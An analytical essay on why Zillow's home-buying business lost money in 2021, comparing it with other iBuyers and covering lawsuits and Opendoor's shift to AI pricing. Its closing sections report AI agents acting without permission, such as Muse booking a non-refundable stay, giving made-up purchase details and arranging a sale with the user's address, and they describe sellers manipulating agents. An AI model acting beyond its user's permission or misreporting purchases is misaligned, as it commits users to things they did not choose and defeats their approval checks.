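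Former employees and the shareholders' lawyers say Zillow knowingly overpaid for homes to catch up with Opendoor. They can point to the overlays, the reduced fees and the finance chief's admission that Zillow had decided to buy faster. Amit Seru, an economist who studied iBuyers with Buchak, partly agrees. In *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021), he says Zillow bid more for standard homes than its own model predicted they were worth.

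Most of the inside testimony is anonymous, and a trial is unlikely to test it because Zillow agreed in October 2026 to settle the shareholders' suit for $212.5 million, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). A more basic objection is that the overlays may have been a sincere forecast of rising prices.

The economists attribute the loss to adverse selection. Buchak and colleagues found that buying and reselling houses this way is profitable only for homes that are easy to price and quick to sell. Seru told Kiger that Zillow, a late entrant, moved beyond such homes because it trusted its valuation model. But he gave no figures on which homes Zillow bought, and the study's purchase data end in 2018. Adverse selection is also always present to some degree, so it would have had to get much worse within a few months to turn Zillow's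 profit into a loss.

Repair delays are one possible cause of the loss, and Zillow cited its renovation backlog when it paused buying in October. One employee reported that a house waiting for repairs cost $225 a day. At that rate, two extra months would cost $13,500, more than half of the $24,738 that Zillow lost on the average home it sold that quarter. However, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the $225 includes the cost of capital and the $24,738 is before interest. The $225 also looks high compared with Zillow's accounts. A delay exposes a home to price changes too, but national prices were still rising that autumn, so on average waiting should have recovered some money.

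The last explanation is that the business was too fragile for any company to run. Even in 2021, a very good year for house prices, Opendoor earned $525 million on the homes it sold and still had an adjusted net loss of $116 million, excluding stock-based pay and a few other items. Its overheads, interest and other costs came to about $29,500 per home sold. But a thin margin can't explain why Zillow failed when it did. Supermarkets also have thin margins, though they don't hold stock for four months while its price changes.

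### Opendoor and Offerpad in late 2021

The table compares what three companies made on each home they sold. Opendoor's results come from its *Form 8-K* (2021) and its *Letter to Shareholders* for the following quarter, and Offerpad's come from Offerpad (2021). All the figures are net of the costs of buying, repairing, holding and selling the home, and Offerpad's is also net of interest.

| 2021 | Homes sold | Profit or loss per home | Share of sale price |
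|---|---|---|---|
| Offerpad, third quarter | 1,673 | +$22,700 | +7.0% |
| Opendoor, third quarter | 5,988 | +$28,000 | +7.5% |
| Opendoor, fourth quarter | 9,794 | +$15,500 | +4.0% |
| Zillow, fourth quarter | 8,353 | −$24,700 | −6.2% |

In the fourth quarter of 2021, Opendoor's homes sold for about $390,000 on average and Zillow's for about $399,000, but Opendoor did about $40,000 better per home. If nobody could have priced homes well enough that year, Opendoor, the largest iBuyer, should have lost money too.

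The $40,000 gap overstates how much worse Zillow was at pricing, because the companies had different profit targets. Opendoor aimed to earn 4 to 6 percent over a full year, while Zillow aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even. Opendoor finished at the bottom of its target range, and Zillow finished about 4 percentage points below the bottom of its own.

Comparing the change in each company's margin gives a similar answer. Between the second and fourth quarters, Opendoor's margin fell by 6.8 points, from 10.8 to 4.0 percent, while Zillow's fell by about 12. Zillow's margin therefore fell about 5 points more than Opendoor's, or about $20,000 on a $400,000 home.

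Opendoor had also been raising its offers. It told shareholders that it had priced homes cautiously at the start of 2021 relative to the price growth it expected, and that its offers moved closer to those expectations during the year. Both companies therefore made the same kind of correction after the same unexpected boom, but when growth slowed, Opendoor still had a 4 percent margin and Zillow had none left.

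The writedowns differed even more. Opendoor wrote down the 17,164 homes it owned at the end of September by $31.6 million, or about $1,800 each. Zillow wrote down its roughly 9,800 homes by about $31,000 each. But writedowns magnify a difference in planned margins. Suppose two companies both overestimate resale prices by 5 percent. The one that planned to earn 5 percent breaks even and writes down little, while the one that planned to break even writes down about 5 percent.

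Opendoor's repair backlog was nearly as bad as Zillow's. It bought 15,181 homes in the third quarter, about two and a half times as many as it sold. At that quarter's sales pace, it would have needed almost nine months to sell every home it owned, compared with almost ten for Zillow. Opendoor said it was "not immune" to labor shortages either. It deliberately slowed its buying toward the end of September, a few weeks before Zillow's pause, and bought 9,639 homes in the fourth quarter. By the end of the year it had worked through the backlog.

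Opendoor made money on its homes even though repairs took longer than usual, so repair delays probably don't explain most of Zillow's loss. They may still have cost Zillow several thousand dollars a home.

Opendoor should have been vulnerable to adverse selection as well. About 45 percent of its third-quarter purchases came from accepting a wider range of homes since the end of 2019. About 35 percent of customers used its virtual home assessment, in which owners inspect their own homes on camera and can easily leave out defects such as a damp basement.

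A company buying under these conditions should end up with many faulty homes, but Opendoor made a profit on average over the next nine months, when most of the homes it bought that summer would have sold. Adverse selection may still have reduced that profit, since a planned margin of 5 percent can absorb a lot of overpayment. Zillow could also have attracted a worse mix of homes, because owners who asked both companies for an offer would have chosen Zillow more often when it had overestimated the value.

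When Zillow Offers closed, real estate agents and some competitors offered another explanation, that Zillow had taken people out of pricing. The Real Deal reported that Zillow had removed most human interaction, although Zillow did use pricing specialists. At RedfinNow, by contrast, specialists reviewed the pricing analysis for every offer, and licensed inspectors visited every home.

RedfinNow's results don't support the idea that human review made the difference in 2021. According to Redfin (2022), the segment that included RedfinNow made a total gross profit of $20,000 in the third quarter of 2021, or about $50 for each of the 388 homes it sold. Opendoor, which boasted of "minimal human intervention" in its data and machine learning systems, made a gross profit of about $34,000 per home. The two companies may not count the same costs, and neither figure includes all overheads, but such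 a large gap suggests that relying on software didn't hurt Opendoor much.

Opendoor's finance chief, Carrie Wheeler, acknowledged that an exceptional housing market had also raised the company's returns, according to RISMedia (2021). She credited seven years of investment in data and pricing models as well. The results can't show how much each contributed.

Even so, Zillow's rivals made money on the homes they sold despite facing the same slowdown and shortage of contractors. Unlike them, Zillow aimed for almost no margin and then, if the former employees are right, added several percent to its offers.

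### Separating the overlay from adverse selection

The example of 100 homes can show how much of a company's loss comes from an overlay and how much from adverse selection. Half the homes are worth $380,000 and half $420,000, and at an offer of $400,000 the company overpays by a total of $600,000. All of that comes from adverse selection, because the offer equals the homes' average value.

Now suppose a 7 percent overlay raises the offer to $428,000. This time, assume that 45 owners of worse homes and 35 owners of better ones accept. The overpayment on each home has two parts:

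overpayment = (offer − average value of all 100 homes) + (average value of all 100 homes − average value of the homes bought)

The first part is the overlay, and the second is adverse selection.

| | Offer of $400,000 | Offer of $428,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Homes bought | 50 | 80 |
| Average value of homes bought | $388,000 | $397,500 |
| Overpayment per home from the overlay | $0 | $28,000 |
| Overpayment per home from selection | $12,000 | $2,500 |
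| Total from the overlay | $0 | $2.24 million |
| Total from selection | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Total overpayment | $600,000 | $2.44 million |

The overlay cuts the cost of adverse selection by two thirds, but the total loss quadruples. More than 90 percent of that loss comes from the overlay.

The overlay's share of the loss doesn't depend much on which owners accept. If 47 owners of worse homes and 27 owners of better ones accept, the overlay accounts for 84 percent of the loss. In the worst case for selection, where the higher offer attracts the last 10 owners of worse homes and no additional owners of better ones, the overlay would still account for about two thirds.

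A company that watched only for adverse selection would wrongly conclude that its buying was improving. At an offer of $400,000, the homes it buys are worth $24,000 less on average than the ones it fails to buy, but at $428,000 the difference is only $12,500. Its purchases would look more representative of the market as its losses grew. To see the problem, it would also have to compare what it paid with the price before the overlay.

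It is therefore hard to blame most of Zillow's loss on a combination of large overlays and severe adverse selection. If the overlays were as large as the former employees say, and if nearly three quarters of owners accepted, as one of them said, a home's hidden quality would have had little effect on whether its owner sold. The higher offers would have attracted owners of good and bad homes alike, and Zillow would have overpaid for both.

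### In 2022, the other iBuyers lose money too

Mortgage rates rose above 7 percent in 2022 for the first time in two decades, and house prices began to fall. The companies that had done well a year earlier lost money.

Opendoor (2022) reported a net loss of $928 million for the third quarter. Offerpad's results come from its announcement on Business Wire.

| Third quarter | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
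| Opendoor: profit or loss per home sold, before interest | +$28,000 | −$3,000 |
| Opendoor: writedown | $31.6 million | $573 million |
| Offerpad: profit or loss per home sold, after interest | +$22,700 | −$4,500 |
| Offerpad: net loss | $15.3 million | $80.0 million |
| Redfin: gross profit of the home-buying segment | $20,000 | −$32.6 million |

A year after Zillow Offers closed, Opendoor, which had seemed much better at pricing homes, had a slightly larger writedown per home. Opendoor's came to about $34,000 for each of the 16,873 homes it owned, or 8.6 percent of their previous value in its accounts. Zillow's had been about $31,000, or 7.5 percent.

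Accounting rules explain part of the writedown. National Mortgage News' *Opendoor writes down home inventory by $573 million in slump* noted that the $573 million counted projected losses with nothing offset against them. Opendoor had also decided to cut its prices to sell faster. But it soon lost money on actual sales. In the fourth quarter of 2022, it sold about 7,500 homes at an average loss of about $28,000, compared with Zillow's average loss of $24,738 a year earlier.

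These losses seem out of proportion to the fall in prices because a company that has counted on prices rising also loses the gain it expected. A national index fell by only 1.3 percent between June and August, Fortune (2022) reported, although prices in Phoenix had dropped 10 percent from their peak.

Suppose a company expects home prices to rise by 1 percent a month, but they fall by half a percent a month instead. Its forecast is off by 1.5 points a month, so over six months it will overestimate the resale price by about 9 percent, or $36,000 on a $400,000 home, even though prices have fallen only 3 percent.

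Offerpad's results make it hard to blame slow repairs for the losses of 2022. It sold homes an average of 97 days after buying them, within its 100-day target, but still lost $4,500 per home after interest and took a $27.5 million writedown. A company can repair and resell homes on schedule and still lose money if the market turns before they sell.

Redfin closed RedfinNow on November 9, 2022. The company had written down its homes by $18 million because it expected to sell them for less than it had paid that year, according to GeekWire (2022). Even without that writedown, the segment had a gross loss of about $27,500 per home on the 530 homes it sold. Redfin's chief executive, Glenn Kelman, told employees that the company had sunk several hundred million dollars into "houses that you yourself wouldn't want to own right now."

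RedfinNow was probably the most cautious of the four companies. People reviewed its offers, and it had started lowering them in March 2021, months before the slowdown. It still lost money on its homes in 2022, but its small size limited the damage. Redfin held about $300 million of homes at the end of September, while Opendoor held $6.1 billion. Redfin expected to lose $22 million to $26 million on home buying in 2022, before overheads.

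The 2022 results support Zillow's claim that prices were too unpredictable, though the 2021 results count against it. Opendoor's margin on the homes it sold was 4 percent in the last quarter of 2021, about 8 percent in the first half of 2022, slightly below zero in the third quarter and roughly −7 percent in the fourth. A company would have had to forecast extremely well to stay within 2 points of breaking even over that period.

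Opendoor's results also support Barton's worry about capital. Its shareholders' equity fell by a third in the first nine months of 2022, from $2.2 billion to $1.5 billion, and its net loss for the full year was about $1.4 billion.

Zillow might well have lost heavily in 2022 if it had stayed in the business, even with careful pricing. If it had owned 10,000 homes and taken the same average writedown as Opendoor, its writedowns would have totaled about $340 million. Closing the business therefore looks sensible, although Zillow could probably have avoided much of the loss that prompted the decision.

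This comparison is limited because Opendoor may have been pushing for growth too. In February 2022 it told shareholders that it expected another record year and planned to enter more markets and buy more types of homes. Some of its losses could have come from that push rather than from a weakness that all iBuyers share. But Offerpad and Redfin also lost money, and Redfin had little interest in growth by then. It's more likely that any company that owns thousands of homes for several months at a time, with a planned margin of about 5 percent, will sometimes lose a lot of money.

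### What the public record can separate

Zillow's loss on a home, compared with its plan to break even, has four parts:

loss = overlay + forecasting error + selection + unplanned costs

The forecasting error is the difference between what the model and the analysts expected similar homes to resell for and what those homes sold for. Selection is how much less the purchased homes were worth than similar ones. Unplanned costs include extra repairs and longer waits.

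The public accounts give only the total loss, 6.2 percent of the sale price in the fourth quarter of 2021. The former data scientist recalled an average overlay of 4 to 8 percent. Without an overlay of that size, and with everything else unchanged, Zillow's return on these homes would have been between −2 and +1 percent, close to the break-even result it had planned.

This estimate fits the comparison with Opendoor, which left about 5 points of Zillow's decline unexplained. It is rough because it relies on one person's memory and assumes Zillow would have bought the same homes at lower prices, when it would really have bought fewer. The other three parts may also have been large but offset one another. For example, the model could have forecast prices too low, as managers believed, while adverse selection and repair delays erased the gain.

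The public evidence points most strongly to Zillow's decision to raise its offers, in a business whose thin margins left almost no room for error, as the cause of its 2021 loss. Those margins made a loss more likely, but Zillow's rivals had them too. Unpredictable prices alone don't explain why Zillow did so much worse than the other companies, and neither does the shortage of contractors.

It can't establish why Zillow raised them by so much. The size of the overlay in each city would help explain why. The overlays were mainly a forecast if Zillow added the most where its analysts expected prices to rise fastest, and mainly a way to grow if it added the most where purchases were furthest behind target. The data scientist said that overlays varied by market, so Zillow's records should contain the answer.

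Measuring adverse selection fully would require Zillow's records of both accepted and declined offers, but a researcher could do part of it with public deeds. Zillow and Opendoor bought homes in many of the same cities, so the researcher could compare what each paid for similar homes in the same zip code and month, and what each got on resale. If Zillow paid more but resold for the same amount, it overpaid for ordinary homes. If it paid more and resold for less, it probably bought worse homes.

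Deeds don't show when a home was repaired, so testing whether repair delays contributed to the loss would require Zillow's own records of when each home entered and left the repair queue. Those records could be used to compare similar homes that Zillow bought in the same week, where contractors started work on some immediately while others sat empty until the autumn.

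## 2022 to 2026: the surviving buyers and the court cases

After RedfinNow closed in November 2022, Opendoor and Offerpad were the only large iBuyers left, and both were losing money on the homes they sold. To limit their losses, they offered owners less and bought fewer homes. Opendoor bought 15,181 homes in the third quarter of 2021. Inman (2025) reported that the company bought 3,504 in the third quarter of 2024 and 1,169 in the third quarter of 2025.

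Opendoor's interim finance chief, Christy Schwartz, said on the *OPEN Q3 2025 Earnings Call* that the company had deliberately put managing risk ahead of growth and bought at wide spreads, meaning large gaps between its offers and expected resale prices. It still lost $90 million that quarter. Just over half of the homes it had on the market had been there for more than 120 days, partly because a company that stops buying is left with the homes that are harder to sell.

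Both companies also developed products that leave more of the price risk with someone else. Opendoor's Cash Now, More Later pays the owner part of the money at closing and more after the home resells, much like the two-payment contract that Zhang and colleagues proposed. Suppose Opendoor pays $340,000 up front for a $400,000 home, and the owner later gets the rest of the resale price, minus fees. If the home sells for $380,000, the owner bears the $20,000 drop, which Opendoor would have borne if it had bought the home outright for $400,000. Offerpad's Cash Offer Marketplace refers owners to other buyers, and its brokerage service lists their homes for a fee.

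### AI takes over more of each purchase

Kaz Nejatian, who came from the e-commerce company Shopify, became Opendoor's chief executive in September 2025. In November, he told investors that the old Opendoor had acted like an asset manager trying to predict the economy, and that "machines are better at pricing assets than humans."

Until mid-October, he said, up to 11 employees worked on each purchase contract. Many purchases now needed only one, whose job was to "audit the machine" for mistakes in underwriting. AI was assessing almost 750 homes a week, and each assessment took about 10 minutes instead of most of a day. AI also decided which repairs a home needed. Opendoor was building software to turn video and audio from an app into a profile of a home's condition, which a standardized inspection would then check.

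A single auditor can catch a mistake about a kitchen or a badly chosen comparable sale, but is much less likely to catch an error shared across offers, because each offer will look consistent with the others.

The new process seems to be cheaper. Operations spending per purchase fell from $8,400 in the second quarter of 2025 to $3,000 a year later, according to Opendoor's *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026). Some of that drop may have come from Opendoor buying far more homes than a year earlier while selling far fewer. Even if the new process accounts for the whole $5,400 saving, that is only 1.6 percent of the value of the average home Opendoor owned, so the saving would disappear if the faster process made Opendoor overpay by another 1.6 percent.

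Nejatian also narrowed the spreads, citing adverse selection. He argued that only people who know something the company doesn't will sell at a large discount, so a wide spread is "a massive red flag."

He is right that low offers attract a worse mix of homes, but raising offers can still increase the total overpayment. In the example of 100 homes, going from $388,000 to $400,000 improved the mix but increased the overpayment from about $80,000 to $600,000. Narrower spreads make sense only if Opendoor has become better at telling good homes from bad ones, or can resell them faster.

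Nejatian said Opendoor would be more like a market maker, profiting from volume and speed rather than from bets on the economy. Zillow had described itself the same way in 2021. A market maker in stocks can often sell within seconds, but a company that holds houses for months cannot avoid betting on house prices.

### Do the results test the new approach?

The first four rows come from Opendoor's second-quarter release, and the last from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026), which summarizes the company's filing of November 5. The final count of homes owned is calculated from purchases and sales.

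| Quarter | Homes bought | Homes sold | Homes owned at end | On the market over 120 days | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | 3,139 | 51% | 7.2% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 1,706 | 1,978 | 2,867 | 33% | 7.7% |
| First, 2026 | 2,474 | 1,921 | 3,420 | 10% | 10.0% |
| Second, 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | 5,459 | 9% | 9.7% |
| Third, 2026 | 4,865 | 2,728 | about 7,600 | 18% | 3.7% |

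Until the summer of 2026, the plan seemed to be working. Opendoor's second-quarter revenue fell 43.7 percent from a year earlier to $883 million, but mostly because it had bought so few homes over the winter. The homes it sold made a profit of 5.8 percent after selling and holding costs, or about $21,800 each.

Nejatian told investors in August, "You no longer have to take my word for it. Run Q2 forward." Opendoor's adjusted net loss that quarter, which leaves out stock-based pay and some other items, was $30 million. To break even, it needed its profit on homes to cover about $81 million in costs. At a profit of $21,800 a home, that meant selling about 3,700 homes a quarter, and it was already buying more than that. At a margin of 4 percent, the low end of its forecast for the next quarter, it would have needed to sell about 5,400.

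Opendoor sold 2,728 homes. Revenue rose 12 percent from a year earlier to $1.02 billion, below its forecast of at least 20 percent growth. The net loss was $218 million, including $96 million of stock-based pay and a $53 million writedown. The shares fell 22 percent the next day, according to *Opendoor Director Dana Hamilton Just Cast a Vote of Confidence* (Liverance, 2026).

At that quarter's pace, Opendoor would need more than eight months to sell the homes it owned. In the autumn of 2021, Zillow would have needed almost ten months and Opendoor almost nine. Opendoor's forecast for the fourth quarter implies little improvement. The company expects revenue to grow by at least 40 percent, and growth of 40 percent would mean selling only about 2,750 homes.

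So far the losses on the homes themselves are much smaller than Zillow's in 2021 or Opendoor's in 2022. The writedown was about $7,000 per home, compared with $31,000 at Zillow and $34,000 at Opendoor in those years. Without it, the gross margin would have been close to 9 percent. Opendoor had also warned that margins usually fall in the third quarter.

The share of Opendoor's homes on the market for more than 120 days is a poor measure of how fast it resells them. When a company buys more homes each quarter, the new listings lower this share even if no old home sells. Opendoor did sell many old homes over the winter, but new listings probably account for some of the drop from 51 to 9 percent.

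The measure also lags behind purchases, because a home that had been on the market for more than 120 days at the end of September must have gone on sale by early June. None of the homes Opendoor bought in the third quarter could count yet, and few from the second could. The share still doubled. If about the same proportion of Opendoor's homes were on the market at both dates, the number listed for more than 120 days nearly tripled.

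The company's early claims of success have a similar problem. Opendoor's *Q1 2026 Open House* (2026) described the homes it bought in January, along with those from the previous quarter, as the best in its history outside the pandemic years. But Opendoor published this on May 7, when it had owned the January homes for about four months at most. Better homes usually sell first, so early results can make a group of homes look more successful than it turns out to be.

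Opendoor publishes its new purchase contracts every week but its resale results every quarter, a mismatch much like the one Zillow's managers faced in 2021. It reported 6,908 contracts in the second quarter and spent only $5 million on marketing. When it last signed more than 6,000, in 2022, it spent $81 million. But higher offers also attract sellers, and raising offers by 1 percent on 6,908 homes would cost more than $20 million.

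In August, Nejatian said that reaching profitability did not depend on a housing recovery, but by November the company was behind on its goal and blamed a slower housing market. A worsening market is harder to withstand than one that fails to recover, but an iBuyer has to survive both. Opendoor had also said in May that it was already profitable, looking twelve months ahead from April 1, on a measure that excludes interest, tax, stock-based pay and some other items. It now expects to lose at least $70 million on that measure in the fourth quarter alone. For the May claim to be true, Opendoor would have to earn at least $74 million in the third quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027 combined.

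Opendoor's results don't yet show whether AI prices and inspects homes as well as people did. The company narrowed its spreads, changed its inspections, reached more sellers directly and expanded Cash Now, More Later at about the same time, and then mortgage rates jumped. To separate the effect of AI from the rest, Opendoor could send an experienced inspector and a human pricer to a random one in 20 homes before making an offer, without showing them the software's figures. After the homes sold, it would know which forecasts had been closer and which defects the software had missed.

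### Offerpad gets smaller and more selective

Offerpad's chief executive, Brian Bair, said in August 2026 that the company had largely finished rebuilding and was "playing offense" (Williams, 2026, *The ‘Rebuilding Phase Is Largely Behind Us,’ Offerpad CEO Says*). Mortgage rates then rose from about 6.7 percent to 7.4 percent in two months, and Offerpad cut back its buying.

*What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Johansen, 2026) reports that Offerpad also declined to buy some homes already under contract because they no longer met its wider margins. Zillow had done the opposite in 2021, buying about 8,600 more homes in the quarter when it stopped making offers. Offerpad's approach limits its losses but weakens the certainty that is an iBuyer's main selling point. A referral to the company's brokerage service may not reassure an owner who has already agreed to buy another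 house.

Offerpad lost $11.5 million in the third quarter on revenue of $78.1 million. It bought 605 homes and completed 324 transactions. About 35 percent of those transactions were fee-based services, so it resold only about 210 homes from its own stock. It ended the quarter with 684 homes, but by early November it had sold or found buyers for another 200, so the backlog may be less serious than it looks.

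Bair now prefers newer homes that need little work, as iBuyers did in the years that Buchak and colleagues studied. Offerpad made about $12,900 per transaction after interest, twice as much as a year earlier. But to cover its quarterly overheads of $13.7 million, it would need about 1,060 transactions a quarter, more than three times its current number. In August, the company's market value was about $18 million (StockStory, *Offerpad (NYSE:OPAD) Misses Q2 CY2026 Sales Expectations, Stock Falls Slightly*, 2026), roughly the price of 50 houses.

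### Jaeger v. Zillow

The shareholders' suit against Zillow, led by investor Jeremy Jaeger, began in November 2021. It accuses Zillow of giving investors false reasons for its good results that summer. Executives credited better pricing models for the jump in purchases, but the shareholders say it came from overlays Zillow was adding to its offers. They also say Zillow presented lower renovation costs as a lasting improvement when it was paying contractors less and doing less work.

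The courts have decided four things in the case.

| Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | If the allegations were true, could they amount to fraud? | Yes for some of them; the district court dismissed the rest |
| August 2024 | Can the shareholders sue as a group? | Yes |
| September 2025 | Was the district court right to allow that? | Yes, according to the Ninth Circuit appeals court |
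| October 2026 | Will the Supreme Court review the appeals court's decision? | No |

None of these decisions required a court to determine what Zillow did. At the first stage, a judge must assume that the shareholders' factual allegations are true.

The later dispute was over how a false statement affects a share price. Suppose a stock trades at $100 and would fall to $80 if investors knew the truth. A reassuring false statement may not raise the price, but if it keeps the price at $100, anyone who buys that day overpays by $20. Lawyers call this inflation maintenance. Since the price didn't move when the company made the statement, shareholders usually cite a later drop, when the truth supposedly came out, as evidence that the statement had kept the price up. The drop supports their claim only if the news that caused it corrected the statement.

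Zillow argued that the lower courts had allowed a class action without checking for that match. It told the Supreme Court that their reasoning "threatens to make class certification virtually automatic in most securities cases," as quoted in Mealey's *Zillow Asks High Court To Clarify Inflation Maintenance Certification Standard* (2026). The objection has some force, because when Zillow announced that it was closing its home-buying business, investors learned that its forecasts had failed but did not learn about the overlays. The shareholders can reply that losses on overpriced homes were exactly what the overlays would lead to.

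Zillow petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court on June 5, according to the docket in *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, the Manhattan Institute (a think tank) and former officials of the Securities and Exchange Commission filed briefs. The court denied the petition on October 5 without giving a reason. The denial means the court won't hear the case, but it doesn't imply agreement with the lower court's decision.

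The district court had scheduled a trial for September 2027, but it will not take place if the judge approves Zillow's $212.5 million settlement. No court has found that the employees' account of the overlays is true, or that Zillow committed fraud. The settlement is about 70 percent of the writedown that ended the business, but its size does not prove either claim, because a company may pay that much to avoid the risk of losing more at trial.

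### The two Opendoor cases

Opendoor's investors also sued, accusing the company of overstating how well its pricing algorithm could adjust to changes in the housing market. That ability mattered financially when home prices started falling in 2022. Opendoor settled for $39 million, and the court gave final approval in January 2026. Approval required the court to find the settlement fair to the investors, but not to decide whether their accusations were true.

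In August 2022, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Opendoor told homeowners it offered market value and made its money from fees, when it was offering less than market value on average and profiting from the difference on resale. Opendoor disputed the allegations, but this case also ended without a trial when the company agreed to pay $62 million and to stop making claims about sellers' savings without good evidence.

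The FTC's allegations didn't depend on the valuation model being wrong, only on how Opendoor described its offers.

### When the model gets the credit

Investors care whether software or people produced a result because the two have different costs. If better software helps a company buy 1,000 more homes, it can use the same software next quarter at little extra cost. If the company gets those homes by paying 4 percent more, it spends an extra $16,000 on each $400,000 home, or $16 million in total, and has to pay the extra again next quarter. This is why the disputed statements about Zillow's second quarter matter, even though Zillow did buy a record number of homes.

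In 2021 Opendoor boasted to investors of "minimal human intervention" in its operations. In 2025 Nejatian told them that a contract could involve up to 11 employees. Both statements could be accurate, since many of the 11 may have handled paperwork rather than prices, but an investor who heard only the first would probably not have guessed the second.

A company can also damage its business by believing its own claims about its software. Suppose a model's estimates are typically off by 7 percent, and analysts and inspectors bring the error down to 4 percent before an offer goes out. If managers see only the final 4 percent and credit the model, they may conclude that the reviewers are an unnecessary expense. Without the reviewers, the error returns to 7 percent, well above the level at which an iBuyer's market share can collapse. Opendoor can rule this out only if it kept records from when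 11 people were still involved, showing the software's original estimate for each home and every change its staff made.

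## 2025 and 2026: what AI agents do when they are given money to spend

At Zillow, software estimated prices and people did nearly everything else. They inspected the homes, signed the contracts, set the purchase target and, if the former employees are right, had the system add several percent to its offers. An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to work through a task in many steps, can handle much more of a purchase itself, including finding a product, bargaining over it, choosing and paying.

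Some of Zillow's problems came from reselling. An agent that buys shoes for its user doesn't need to forecast their resale price in four months or wait for repairs. An agent that runs a shop does resell what it buys, though usually much sooner. Adverse selection is still a risk in any purchase where the seller knows more than the buyer, such as a used laptop with a failing battery. Repeated errors are still a risk too, because a program that overvalues one laptop will probably overvalue similar ones.

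Agents can also lose money because sellers can argue with them. A homeowner could fill in Zillow's form favorably but couldn't argue with its pricing model, whereas a seller can write to an agent, invent a deadline or a rival bidder, and try different wording after a refusal. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of accepting a bad deal on each independent attempt, a seller who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A human buyer would probably stop answering long before the hundredth attempt.

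### What Dots and Muse can buy

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026. Six weeks later, more than 10 million people had set it up. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that shopping was its most common use and that the average purchase was over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Spending was so far above expectations that Meta had the payment company Stripe raise credit limits in the first week.

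On November 13, OpenAI gave its competing agents, called Dots, their own payment system, ChatGPT Wallet, starting with US subscribers to the Pro plan. On December 2, it opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026).

OpenAI's and Meta's payment rules both require an agent to get the user's approval before spending money. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the seller sees the real one. Meta says that Muse also needs a separate approval for each purchase, even at a store the user has already connected, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).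 One Muse payment option uses a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase.

These controls protect the card better than they prevent the agent from buying the wrong product. The price of a shoe in the wrong size looks plausible, as GeekRadar points out, so the user has to notice the size.

Who pays for a mistake depends on what went wrong. ChatGPT Wallet preserves the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, such as a defective item, and the seller's rules cover returns. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. That record should help the user if the agent orders something else, but it helps the seller if the agent recommends a poor product and the user approves it. Zillow's main problem was overpaying, and a user who pays $30 too much for a product that works probably has nothing to dispute.

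OpenAI expects users to let agents make more purchasing decisions over time, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, also describes the goal as giving the agents more control.

Some sellers have refused to deal with agents. Amazon blocked Muse from its checkout within two weeks of the launch, partly because Muse did not identify itself while browsing, according to The News International's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from checkouts* (2026). United Airlines said in November that it would stop agents from booking tickets, and the financial companies Schwab and JPMorgan are also blocking them.

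Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. It would earn that fee whether or not the purchase was a good one, much as Zillow's dashboard counted homes bought before anyone knew what they would sell for. But Meta also has a reason to keep users happy, and there is no public evidence that the planned fee has changed what Muse recommends. OpenAI isn't taking a cut of purchases for now.

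Opendoor bought about $1.65 billion worth of homes in the third quarter of 2026, at roughly $340,000 each, or about 1,700 times the average Muse purchase. But Opendoor hasn't said that it lets an agent bargain with owners and buy their homes unaided.

### Commitments that users didn't expect

Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) drew on internal posts in which Meta employees described Muse taking actions they hadn't requested. Waldvogel (2026) quotes Reuters' account of an employee who reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. According to Constantin's *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (2026), Meta called the episodes isolated incidents.

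Employees also reported that Muse gave them made-up information about purchases. This could undermine the approval step, because a user who relies on the agent's summary of an order can approve something that doesn't exist or isn't as described.

An agent can also commit its user without paying for anything. Matt Robb used Meta's AI agent, Muse, to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. Screenshots he posted show that Muse bargained with a buyer, agreed on a price, shared his address and arranged a pickup. Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Robb hadn't realized anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones that Robb had granted. An approval step at checkout would not have prevented this, because Robb was the seller.

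A few reports among 10 million users can't show how often this happens, but they describe a different kind of failure from Zillow's. Zillow paid too much for homes it meant to buy, while the Airbnb guest didn't mean to book at all.

### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs have studied what happens when an agent runs a small business. In June 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* described the first phase, in which a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes, a popular novelty, for much less than it had paid.

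The second phase, which Anthropic (2025) reported that December, went better. Anthropic switched to newer models, gave Claudius a web browser, made sure it could always see what each item had cost, and let it collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Another agent, which designed custom merchandise, made a profit on some of the tungsten cubes.

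IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that the changes came at the same time, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of any one of them. Anthropic thought one of the most useful was requiring Claudius to research a new product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. A shop selling snacks and T-shirts can tolerate that delay more easily than an iBuyer, whose customers are paying for speed.

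Claudius still couldn't pay suppliers, because Anthropic deliberately withheld that ability so that the agent would always check with a person before buying. People also delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and got the agents out of bad deals. The profits therefore show that the agent got better at finding products and setting prices, but not that it could safely control the money.

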